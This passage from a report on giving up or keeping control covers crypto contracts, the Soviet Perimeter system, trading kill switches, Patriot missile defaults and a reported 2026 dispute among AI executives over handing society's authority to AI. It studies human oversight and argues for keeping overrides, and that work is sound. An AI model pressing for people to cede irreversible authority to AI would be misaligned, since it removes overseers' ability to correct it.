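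Storm had hoped to escape blame, but US prosecutors charged him and his co-founder Roman Semenov with money laundering, and Dutch authorities arrested a third developer, Alexey Pertsev. The developers had also not made the whole system unchangeable. In 2022 people could still alter some of its contracts, such as a register of the middlemen who pay transaction fees on users' behalf.

Giving up control brought the developers and their honest users roughly the benefits they expected, but much of the harm fell on the victims of the thefts, who had no say in the decision. The main weakness of Schelling's argument as a guide for operators is that an operator who can't give in to a robber also can't respond to a court or a victim, and may consider only the robber when deciding whether to give up control.

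#### Frozen wallets and a rewritten ledger

Parity Technologies made Ethereum wallets that required several people to approve each payment, which is a sensible defence against theft and coercion. All the wallets relied on code in one shared contract. Fortune (2017) reported that in November 2017 a user made himself the owner of that contract and then deactivated it. Every such wallet created since 20 July stopped working. According to IBTimes UK's *Ethereum wallet firm was warned about critical bug*, the user did it by accident, and the company had heard about the weakness three months earlier. The freeze covered 587 wallets holding about 514,000 ether, then worth $162 million.

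Parity's design allowed its shared contract to be destroyed, a power nobody needed, but didn't let wallet owners connect their wallets to a replacement, which they all now needed to do. Schelling's reasoning supports removing the first power, and Arrow and Fisher's supports adding the second.

The cryptocurrency researcher Patrick McCorry told Fortune that only a "hard fork" could bring the contract back. In a hard fork, the people who run a blockchain's computers adopt new rules, and can use them to override what a contract has done. Ethereum's users had already done this once, after an attacker in June 2016 drained about 3.6 million ether, worth more than $50 million, from The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract. The fund's rules kept the attacker from cashing out for several weeks, which left time to organise a fork. In July the fork moved the money to a contract where investors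 could reclaim it. A minority objected that nobody should rewrite the ledger, and kept the original version running as Ethereum Classic.

An unchangeable contract can therefore be permanently beyond its authors' control but still within the network's. Parity's users also asked for a fork, but never got one. They had lost about 0.5% of all ether, whereas the DAO attacker had taken more than 4%, and there was no deadline for a decision. Many people also thought that a second rescue would lead to a third, and then to demands from governments. In this report's terms, the Parity money is an entrenched loss, because the people who could recover it won't accept the consequences of doing so.

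#### A stop that took a week

Compound, a lending service on Ethereum, kept the power to change its contracts but made changes slow. Its founding company had passed control to the holders of its COMP token. Any change had to go through a review, a vote and a waiting period, which together took at least seven days. According to Blockworks, the delay was meant to prevent anyone from rushing malicious code through and to take the company out of the main decision-making role.

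On 29 September 2021, an update to how Compound rewarded its users took effect. Token holders had approved it by 729,781 votes to none, according to Compound's newsletter. The update contained a bug that let some users claim far too much. Robert Leshner, the company's founder, said nobody had a way to switch the rewards off. He put the worst case at 280,000 COMP, about $80 million, because the faulty contract held no more than that. Users had already taken about 168,000 COMP when The Block published *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded*.

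The limit didn't hold because anyone could trigger a top-up from a larger reserve, and someone did. Tom's Hardware's *Compound Labs Accidentally Gave Away $162 Million of Its COMP Token* gives the eventual total and describes Leshner as counting on users to return the tokens.

People noticed the bug quickly, and within hours one token holder proposed pausing the rewards. The proposal won its vote by 1,045,810 to 162,221. But the service had a built-in delay of a week, while the bug could do harm within hours. When the pause was finally ready, the proposer withdrew it on 6 October because it would have broken other companies' software that relied on claiming COMP.

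A waiting period gives people time to object to a hostile change. Compound applied the same waiting period to stopping rewards, which only prolonged the fault. A small group able to pause rewards but not redirect them could have acted on the first day, with much less risk of theft or coercion. The group would still have needed to find out beforehand whose software a pause would break.

### Perimeter

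The best-known military candidate for deliberate abdication is Perimeter, a Soviet system for retaliating after a nuclear strike had killed the country's leaders. Hunt repeats the description "a real-world doomsday machine" in *The Dead Hand*, a review of David Hoffman's 2009 history of the same name. A true doomsday machine would be the most extreme case of Schelling's argument, since nobody would attack a country that was certain to retaliate and could not be persuaded, frightened or bribed into holding back.

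The available accounts describe something less automatic. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, a student essay that draws heavily on Hoffman's book, says that development began in 1974 and the system entered service in 1985. Three conditions had to hold before it would allow a launch:

- The leadership had given permission in advance.
- The system had lost contact with political and military commanders.
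- Sensors had picked up the light, radioactivity, shaking and air pressure that nuclear explosions on Soviet soil would cause.

The decision then passed to three duty officers in a deep bunker. If they chose to fire, command rockets would take off and broadcast orders to the surviving missiles, which could launch even if their crews were dead.

On this account, the system kept humans in the loop at its last step, where three officers had to approve the launch. How much their approval meant is a matter of opinion, since the situation has never happened. Valery Yarynich, one of the designers, called the officers a "last layer of sanity" and thought they might see no point in firing when half the world was already gone. Hoffman thought that a well-drilled crew with a short checklist would simply press the button.

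It is also unclear whether Perimeter ever had a fully automatic mode. Beudot leaves this open, while Hoffman's history reports that the Soviets considered such a system and decided against it. Most of the public evidence comes from a few former insiders. There is even less public evidence about the system's present condition, though Beudot says it is still in service.

Its purpose is disputed as well. A deterrent works only if the other side has heard of it, and the Soviet government kept Perimeter secret. The American analyst Bruce Blair described it publicly in 1993, after the Soviet Union had ceased to exist. Yarynich and another Russian source, Alexander Zheleznyakov, said in interviews with Wired magazine, quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, that its builders wanted to restrain their own side. After American Pershing II missiles arrived in West Germany in 1983, Soviet planners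 expected to have only 10 to 15 minutes between a radar warning and the first explosion. A leader who feared losing the ability to retaliate would be tempted to launch on the warning alone. With Perimeter switched on, the leader could wait, and the system would stand down if the warning turned out to be a false alarm.

Yarynich had worked on the system and had reason to describe it favorably, but his account explains its secrecy better than deterrence does. False alarms were a real danger. Beudot cites more than 100 errors in the American warning system over one 18-month period. If Yarynich was right, Perimeter fits Arrow and Fisher's argument better than Schelling's, because it let leaders put off an irreversible act until they knew more.

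The leaders did give up some control. Beudot writes that Leonid Brezhnev dreaded having to order a nuclear strike, and that the system appealed to an ageing leadership partly because it relieved them of that responsibility. But they would have handed the decision more to three officers than to a machine. Limits on weapons that fire without anyone's approval are a separate question.

### The dispute of November 2026

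In late 2026 the heads of several AI companies argued in public about a much larger handover. Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, had already raised the subject in an October lecture at Harvard. He said people in the AI industry share a "silent consensus" that machines will replace humans as the driving force behind society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that they agree because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. He published the lecture on 18 November as an essay, *The Silent Consensus*, presenting it as his own view and not necessarily OpenAI's.

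A week later, on 25 November, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported in Axios that a similar view was common inside OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. According to people familiar with internal discussions, some employees had come to agree that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Mills also reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in February of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Amodei had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. A spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control and that Anthropic trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

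Three days before BNN Bloomberg published *Anthropic chief says claims that he wants humans to ‘surrender’ to AI* (2026), Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Earlier that month, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have "agency over the future". The article quotes him as adding that curing cancer in exchange for losing all control over that future was "a terrible sales pitch". Neither man named Anthropic.

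Amodei answered the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported that he accused Axios of confusing letting AI govern society with letting an AI system carry out a task from beginning to end. He opposed the first, but thought that letting AI drive cars, design cancer drugs or write software was often clearly desirable. Some of these uses, he added, might need to slow down or stop, and he particularly wanted people to supervise AI systems that build their successors. Axios stood by its report.

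Amodei also complained that rival executives repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). The complaint has some merit, since all three companies sell systems that take over more and more work. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) made a similar complaint about Amodei, arguing that nobody had voted for a project to build machines that replace people, so its leaders can't claim democratic support for it.

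In public, all three executives reject giving AI authority over society, so they agree more than the headlines suggested. The evidence that some Anthropic employees want to give AI that authority comes from anonymous sources, and Axios didn't report how many hold this view or whether they want people to be able to take the authority back.

Whether a handover can be reversed matters more than Amodei's distinction between governing and doing a task. A country could let AI set its interest rates for a one-year trial, with a central bank ready to resume. It could also let AI drive all its cars, and after 30 years have no cars with steering wheels and nobody who knows how to drive. Driving is only a task, while setting interest rates is part of governing, but handing over driving would be much harder to reverse.

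According to Mills, supporters of a handover argue that people should drive much less, if at all, once there is statistical evidence that self-driving cars are safer. As with the hospital's dispensary, that is a reason to use the machines but not to give up the override.

A better argument for permanence is that people may become too poor at judging very capable systems for their overrides to help. With a 1% chance of a fault, the machine in the two-period example would be worth 9.3 on average in period two. An operator who couldn't recognise the fault would do best never to step in, so the fallback would be worth nothing. Even with a perfect warning, the fallback would be worth only 0.64. But those figures are for a loss of 60. If the loss were 60,000, a fallback with a reliable warning would be worth about 600, even with a 1% chance of a fault. Years of safe driving are good evidence of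 how often the cars crash, but they don't show how much a society would lose if it gave AI systems authority over its government and they turned out to be wrong.

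## Stopping automated trading in time

An operator that keeps an override still has to use it before serious harm occurs. Trading is a good place to study whether people do this, because the harm can be measured in dollars, computers record the time of every order, and regulators publish detailed timelines of the worst failures. These records can be used to measure both how long people take to intervene and how long it takes for harm to occur.

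### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In 2012 Knight Capital accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. The fullest account of its collapse is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

The fault was in a router, a program that takes a customer's order and splits it into smaller orders for the exchanges. The router still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg used to count the shares it had traded and stop when the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code without retesting Power Peg, so if anything started Power Peg again, it would keep sending orders after the customer's order was filled.

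In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme aimed at small investors. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. Knight did not require a second technician to check the work.

The first sign of trouble was a series of e-mails that an internal system began sending at 8:01 a.m. on 1 August. They mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled", and the system had sent 97 by the time the market opened at 9:30. Nobody acted on the e-mails, which Knight hadn't designed as alerts and staff generally didn't read.

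After the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and it had sold short another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions.

At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that held trades Knight's systems couldn't match to a customer's order. But the account collected trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the trades came from. Their main monitoring tool displayed positions only after the trades had happened and couldn't block orders. It raised no automatic alerts and didn't show the account's limit, which staff had to remember. It also lagged when trading was heavy.

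That limit was $2 million. Knight's positions reached $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, growing by an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, an automatic block linked to the limit would have tripped in about a second. The final loss was about 7% of the positions, so as a rough estimate, a stop at any other time would have saved 7% of the value of the positions it prevented.

| Time until the router stops | Unwanted positions | Approximate loss |
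|---|---|---|
| 0.8 seconds | $2 million | $140,000 |
| 1 minute | $148 million | $10 million |
| 3.5 minutes | $517 million | $36 million |
| 10 minutes | $1.5 billion | $102 million |
| 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

These are averages, and the real rate must have varied. The table also assumes that the account started empty and that every dollar of unwanted shares cost the same to get rid of. Large positions usually cost proportionately more, so an early stop would probably have cost less than the table shows. These simplifications matter little for the automatic block, which would have tripped within a minute and a half even if the positions had at first grown at a hundredth of the average rate.

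The time to harm depends on how much the operator can afford to lose. If Knight could have survived a loss of $50 million, it had about five minutes to stop the router. In five minutes, people can sometimes notice a problem and switch something off, but they can rarely find a fault in a large program. Knight's staff tried to find the fault first, while the router kept trading.

The engineers also wrongly blamed the new code installed that week and removed it from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still held Power Peg, and the flag on incoming orders now started it there too. This spread the fault from one server to all eight, although undoing the latest change is usually a sensible first step.

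Knight could have disconnected the router from the market first and done most of the diagnosis afterwards. It had no procedure telling staff when to do this, and the SEC concluded that it needed one. Disconnecting would have harmed its business as a broker by leaving some customers' orders unfilled, so staff without clear instructions had reason to hesitate. Knight knew how to build an automatic stop. One of its trading groups had strategies that shut down when their profits or losses passed a limit.

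### Warnings and hard blocks at Citigroup

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London trading arm wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The order screen had one box for the basket's value and another for the number of units of a share index, and the trader mistakenly typed 58 million into the second. A unit was worth about $7,684, so the software prepared to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. The *Final Notice* (2024) in which Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined the firm gives a minute-by-minute account of the order.

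The trader checked the total, but a price feed was down and the software used a price of −1 instead. For 58 million units, this gave a total of −58 million, the figure the trader expected for a sale of $58 million. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total.

At 08:56 a box popped up with 711 warnings, of which the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the banking supervisor that also fined the firm, counts 65 warnings about hard blocks, which a trader can't override. The other 646 were by implication about soft blocks, which a trader can override. The most useful warning would have been the one about the size of the whole basket, but because of the missing prices it read only that the value could not be found. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without scrolling down. A last box showed a total of about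 $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

| What happened to the order | Stocks | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks on single stocks cancelled it | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected it | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended it during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Nothing stopped it until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The soft warnings did not stop any of the selling. By the time the trader cancelled the order, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares across 13 countries, and a broad index of European shares had briefly dropped by about 4%. The firm lost $48 million and received two fines totalling almost £62 million.

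A soft block requires a person to approve an order, but one click approved 646 exceptions, and the list left out the most important fact. More warnings would have made this worse. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's market regulators, now recommends requiring traders to take an active step to override a soft block, such as entering the order's details again. That helps with careless clicking, but it would help less if a trader typed the same number into the same wrong box again. Asking for the total value of the sale would be a better test.

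The hard blocks worked without human attention, but Citigroup had set them too high. They allowed orders of up to $2 billion in a single stock, 34 times the value of the whole basket the trader had intended. London also had no hard limit on the basket as a whole. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, and it would have cancelled the entire order. London got the same limit eleven days after the accident.

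Hard blocks also stop good orders, so firms are tempted to loosen them. One of Citigroup's controls suspended trading in a stock if its price had moved too far since the order arrived. The firm raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic was making prices jump, and then didn't review it for two years. On the day of the accident, the control suspended only eight orders. Somebody needs to set a hard block's threshold in advance, when there is time to think, and review it later.

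Trading began at 08:56:40. The trader noticed an unexpected position on a risk screen at 09:07, more than ten minutes later, and cancelled the order at 09:10:30 after several attempts. Diagnosing the problem, deciding what to do and acting took three and a half minutes, even though the trader was dealing with a single order and recognised the mistake. At Knight's average rate of loss, that delay alone would have cost about $36 million.

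Citigroup had more time than Knight because its trading algorithm was designed to spread each sale over the rest of the day. In nearly 14 minutes it sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it had received. Slowing a system down delays harm, and this can be easier than making people react faster.

The monitoring teams did not help the problem get noticed sooner. The usual team was on leave, and the desk covering for it didn't act on 284 alerts about oversized orders. As the market fell, the covering desk phoned other desks and checked the news to find out why. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team e-mailed about the problem at 09:31, twenty minutes after the trader had dealt with it.

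### The flash crash and a five-second pause

Knight and Citigroup each had one faulty source of orders, and stopping it would have ended the trouble. On 6 May 2010 American markets crashed and recovered within 36 minutes, and the order that set off the fall was deliberate. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes at length from the official inquiry by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, and adds an analysis of trading records. The inquiry drew on an early version of the paper, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

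At 2:32 p.m., with investors already nervous, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company used an algorithm that aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

Using volume in this way assumes that heavy trading means plenty of buyers. But high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were soon passing the same contracts among themselves. Volume per minute during the crash was nearly eight times its earlier level. An algorithm that takes a fixed share of the volume sells faster in proportion, even if hardly anyone wants to keep what it sells. By 2:45 this one had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the price had fallen by 5.1% in 13 minutes. Buy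 orders waiting in the market had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning.

At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers automatically paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The IFM (2011), a financial education institute, explains that traders can enter, change or cancel orders during such a pause, but the exchange doesn't carry any out. When trading resumed, prices steadied, and over the next 23 minutes they rose by 6.4%. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the seller's algorithm kept selling into the rising market until 2:51.

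The five-second pause helped by removing the advantage of being first and giving buyers time to place new orders, though it was far too short for a person to work out what was wrong with the market. Kirilenko and colleagues argue that high-frequency traders hadn't caused the crash but had made it worse by rushing to take the last available buy orders ahead of slower traders. Nobody could do this while trading was paused.

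Individual shares did much worse. The Economist's *What caused the flash crash* (2010) explains that firms which normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had programmed their systems to pause when prices moved too far. The systems paused as designed, which removed most of the buyers. Many small investors had left instructions to sell if a price fell to a certain level, and these sales went through at almost any price. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

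An automatic stop that protects one firm can therefore hurt the market if every firm has one. Slowing trading on one exchange can also hurt the market if other exchanges carry on as normal. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in stocks whose prices were moving sharply, while other exchanges did not. Euromoney's *FX comment* reports the regulators' early hypothesis that this mismatch made matters worse.

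### The remedies, from the order to the whole market

#### Limits before an order leaves the firm

The SEC adopted the American rule on this subject, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010, and it was already in force when Knight failed. Brokers must have controls that block orders that would exceed the firm's capital limits, have a plainly wrong price or size, or look like duplicates. They must review these controls every year, and the chief executive must certify them. Knight was the first firm punished under the rule and paid a $12 million penalty, according to the SEC (2013).

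EU rules are more specific about the checks. The ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) lists five that firms should normally apply to every order:

- A price collar rejects orders priced too far from the market.
- A maximum value rejects orders worth too much.
- A maximum volume rejects orders for too many shares.
- A message limit caps how many instructions the firm can send to an exchange.
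- An execution throttle caps how many times a strategy can repeat itself.

These have to be hard blocks that traders cannot bypass by changing the settings or splitting a blocked order into smaller pieces. ESMA also wants firms to compare the running total of child orders with the original order. If a customer asks for 1,000 shares and the router has already bought 1,000, the next child order should fail. Power Peg had lost this check in 2005, and an independent copy outside the router would have stopped the fault on the first customer's order.

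A hard limit is fast because people have already made the slow decisions about what counts as a problem and what should happen in response. When a fault occurs, the system only has to compare two numbers.

#### Halts for a stock or a whole market

After the 2010 crash, the SEC worked with the exchanges on limits to how far a single stock could move before trading in it paused. Each US stock now has a price band that moves with its recent average price. If trading stays stuck at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, every exchange stops trading the stock for five minutes. All share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, for another 15 minutes if it falls 13%, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20%. The two 15-minute halts don't apply near the end of the trading day.

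Because these halts cover every exchange at once, they avoid the mismatch of 2010, but they are a poor defence against a fault inside one firm. Knight was buying some stocks and selling others in nearly equal amounts, so it could lose $460 million without moving the whole index far. Halts in single stocks would have interrupted some of the trading, but Knight's orders were spread over 154 stocks.

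#### The kill function

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function. In an emergency, they must be able to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every exchange they use. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) clarifies that firms can use a combination of switches and procedures instead of one physical button, provided that a single decision by the firm leads to the immediate withdrawal of all or any chosen part of the orders.

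The regulation also covers what people need to use the kill function. Firms should always know which algorithm, trader or client is behind each order, and compliance staff must have access to the function or be able at all times to reach someone who does. This is a sensible answer to the problem Compound had in 2021, when nobody had the authority to stop a faulty payout in less than a week.

Cancelling orders doesn't reverse completed trades or stop a faulty program from sending new orders. Knight's router was trading so quickly that cancelling the orders waiting at any one moment would have achieved little, and the firm had to stop the router itself. The European Commission separately requires firms to test that they can switch an algorithm off when markets are under stress. A kill function also depends on somebody realising that their own firm is causing the problem, and Citigroup's covering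 desk had not realised this when the trader cancelled the order.

### Do halts calm markets?

The E-mini's recovery in 2010 is the best-known evidence that trading pauses make a difference. The price turned at the moment of the pause, and the share market offers a rough comparison. CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange, told Congress that share prices had moved almost exactly with the E-mini until then, but kept falling when the E-mini stopped. CME was defending its own product, and market-makers were also withdrawing from shares that afternoon. Still, the timing is hard to explain if the pause made no difference.

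Kirilenko and colleagues recommend using short pauses more widely, with an auction to restart trading so that buyers and sellers return together. Their trading records show how high-frequency traders behaved without a pause. The case for pausing comes from this single example and an economic model, so the proposal is reasonable but has had little testing. An advisory committee to the American regulators also thought the pause had worked well. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, the committee warned that five seconds could be too short if major news moved the market.

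The main argument against trading halts is that they may make investors sell sooner. Investors who expect trading to halt once the market has fallen 7% may sell at 5%, while they still can, and so push the fall to 7%. Economists call this the magnet effect, and Avanidhar Subrahmanyam modeled it in 1994.

China seemed to provide an example in January 2016. A new rule stopped share trading for 15 minutes after the market fell 5%, and for the rest of the day after it fell 7%. On the rule's first day, 4 January, trading paused at 5%, and the fall reached 7% within minutes of trading resuming. On 7 January, this took a minute or two. The authorities suspended the rule that night, after four days of trading.

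When American markets halted trading in March 2020, there was no stampede like the one in China. As the pandemic spread, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 triggered a halt on four days in two weeks, and the index did not reach the next threshold, at 13%, on any of them. The halts did not end the selling, however. Prices fell further after three of them, and on 16 March the index closed 12% down.

The difference in design probably matters. After the first halt, investors in China were two percentage points from a closure for the rest of the day, while those in the United States were six points from another 15-minute break. Traders have much less reason to rush to sell before a short pause than before a closure. Neither episode isolates the effect of the halts, because markets that fall by 5% or 7% on bad news often keep falling anyway. The evidence favours short pauses that cover every exchange, with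 trigger levels set far apart.

### What regulators say about AI in trading

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. Some of its criticisms apply directly to AI, though it doesn't discuss AI by name. Some firms that used other companies' algorithms had a poor understanding of how those algorithms were developed, and relied on the supplier to test them in simulated markets. In some firms, compliance staff knew too little about the technology to challenge it.

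The FCA found that all ten firms had adequate controls on orders before they were sent, but it relied on the firms' own assessments, supporting documents and meetings. Knight's staff had also reviewed their controls and concluded that the firm complied with Rule 15c3-5. They had listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked, but had not asked what would happen if the router malfunctioned. At Citigroup, internal auditors tested 19 controls on the relevant trading business in 2018 and judged that all were operating effectively, although four were badly designed. The PRA later criticised the firm for testing each system separately and never following an order through all of them.

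ESMA's briefing, published on 26 February 2026 as non-binding guidance for national regulators (ESMA, 2026), explicitly discusses AI. It describes firms that use techniques such as reinforcement learning and generative AI to produce trading signals, which conventional algorithms then turn into orders, often without human intervention. Under the guidance, firms should account for the risks of these signals when they set their limits.

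ESMA is also concerned that many small recalibrations can gradually lead a model to behave in ways nobody has tested. Firms must retest after any material change, and they should watch for small changes that add up to one. They should be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. They must also be able to suspend a supplier's software without the supplier's consent, which matters more as firms rent their models from a few large companies. The EU's AI Act doesn't currently treat algorithmic trading as a high-risk use, so these expectations are based mainly on the older trading rules.

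It makes sense to rely on the older rules for the failures they were written for. A $4 billion limit stops a $444 billion order whether the cause was a tired trader, a forgotten function or a neural network, and nobody has to understand the network first. Such limits help less if models at many firms respond to the same news by selling at once, each within its own limits. The seller in 2010 intended to sell all 75,000 contracts, so a check for mistaken orders would not have stopped the sale.

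## Choosing what a weapon does when nobody intervenes

A trading firm can set its software to stop when something looks wrong, because an unsent order usually costs little. An air defence crew has no similarly safe default, because holding fire may let a real missile kill people on the ground, and firing may kill the crew of a friendly aircraft.

The American Patriot system, which shoots down aircraft and missiles, can be set either to hold fire or to fire by default. In semi-automatic mode, the computer identifies and ranks threats but fires only if a person authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless a person stops it. Crews have the same radar, screens and missiles in both modes. The choice of mode matters when the crew doesn't act in time, perhaps because they haven't noticed a problem or are still deciding.

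In those cases, firing is the better default if

chance the target is hostile × harm if it gets through > chance it is friendly × harm of shooting it down

If nine out of ten targets are hostile, the system should fire by default unless hitting a friendly aircraft is more than nine times as bad as letting a missile through. If only one in ten is hostile, it should hold fire by default unless letting a missile through is more than nine times as bad as hitting a friendly aircraft. The right default therefore depends on the share of targets that are hostile, which can change within days of the start of a war.

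### How automatic mode became normal

Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from the firing logic of Safeguard, a system the United States briefly deployed in the 1970s to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Friendly aircraft don't fly there, and commanders facing a nuclear attack would accept a high risk of error. Patriot covers much lower, busier airspace, where a computer can more easily mistake one thing for another. Hawley, who worked on development studies for Patriot from the late 1970s, found the mode's rules too "brittle" to use against ordinary aircraft, meaning they handled unusual or ambiguous cases badly. When the Army fielded Patriot in January 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. The mode stayed in the system because it already existed and might help in some Cold War emergencies.

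From 1988 the Army upgraded Patriot to engage short-range ballistic missiles. When Iraq fired Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War, semi-automatic mode gave crews too little help against such fast missiles, so they switched to automatic. There were reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but Patriot hit none, and the war convinced the Army that automatic mode worked. The physicist Theodore Postol soon disputed this, arguing from video of the engagements that Patriots had missed most of the Scuds.

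In 1992, while working on a project for the air defence community at Fort Bliss, Hawley reviewed the research on people and automation and concluded that using Patriot in automatic mode would lead to trouble. He urged the developers of the system and its training to be cautious, and wrote a paper to support his case, but did not persuade them. The paper went unpublished, and he moved on to other work after the project ended late that year. The Army then gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced soldiers. Tests showed that the computer sometimes misidentified what it was tracking. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) reports that developers never fully fixed this and that the findings weren't included in crews' training. By 2002, official guidance made automatic mode the default, according to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre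 that studies technology and security.

The Army was unlikely to heed Hawley's warning after a war that seemed to have proved him wrong. He could predict what kind of mistake crews would make but not when, which he admits is typical of his field. The Army also never faced a single decision to which it could apply his advice, because control of Patriot changed "by degrees" as engineers added automation for each new threat. Hawley's account is partly about how he was proved right, but others reached similar conclusions. The Army's board of inquiry into the 2003 accidents criticised Patriot training for its "rote drills", and the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended moving towards a "man-in-the-loop" approach.

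### Two friendly aircraft in eleven engagements

The Army sent Patriot to Iraq in 2003 expecting heavy missile attacks. But in the first 30 days there were nine ballistic missile attacks and 41,000 aircraft sorties, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every attack, according to Defense Science Board figures cited in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*.

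By Hawley's count, American Patriot units successfully engaged ballistic missiles nine times and destroyed friendly aircraft twice. Two mistakes in 41,000 flights is one in 20,500, but it is also two of eleven engagements, or 18%. The error rate among flights that came near a Patriot battery was higher than one in 20,500, since many of the 41,000 never did. But when missiles are so rare and aircraft so common, friendly aircraft can make up a large share of even a very accurate system's targets.

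The first was a British Tornado, on 22 March. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery never registered the signal that should have identified the Tornado as friendly, because either the aircraft's transponder failed or the battery could not receive its signal. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through another battery, and had a poor picture of the surrounding air traffic. The rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence, and it did, killing both airmen. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide, and that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing.

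Some Patriot units then put their launchers on standby, which left the system in automatic mode but kept it from firing. Commanders apparently wanted a second look at each target. Hawley describes what happened next, on 2 April:

1. Radar interference made the system report a ballistic missile that didn't exist.
2. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, who oversaw several batteries, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready."
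3. He only wanted them to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which he either didn't know or forgot in the rush.
4. The first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready.
5. Near the expected target, the interceptor switched on its own seeker. It found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

Another account contradicts this one. According to Brookings, a 2019 report from the Center for Naval Analyses says that the operator approved the computer's recommendation to fire without checking it. CSET also says that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the shot. Hawley worked on the Army's assessment of the accidents and read the documents from its inquiries, so his account of the launch is probably more reliable. If the other account is right, requiring approval wasn't enough either, because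 the operator just agreed with the computer. That would be automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system without checking it enough.

### The Navy's approach

The US Navy has a similar weapon, Aegis, which defends ships. CSET's comparison shows that the two systems have nearly equivalent settings:

| What the system does | Aegis setting | Patriot setting | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
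| Identifies threats and waits for a person to engage them | Auto SM | Semi-automatic | It holds fire |
| Engages threats that meet set conditions | Auto-Special | Automatic | It fires |

The Army and Navy use these settings differently, and CSET describes the Army as biased towards the system and the Navy towards the human. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a target, and they can do this by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. They learn from their training material that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft may be faulty and that the responsibility is theirs.

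The record doesn't show that the Navy's approach is safer. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. By CSET's account, Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew, which was fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a military aircraft descending towards them. A person made the decision to fire, and it killed about a hundred times as many people as Patriot's two mistakes in 2003. These incidents are too few to rank the two approaches, especially as the crews faced different dangers.

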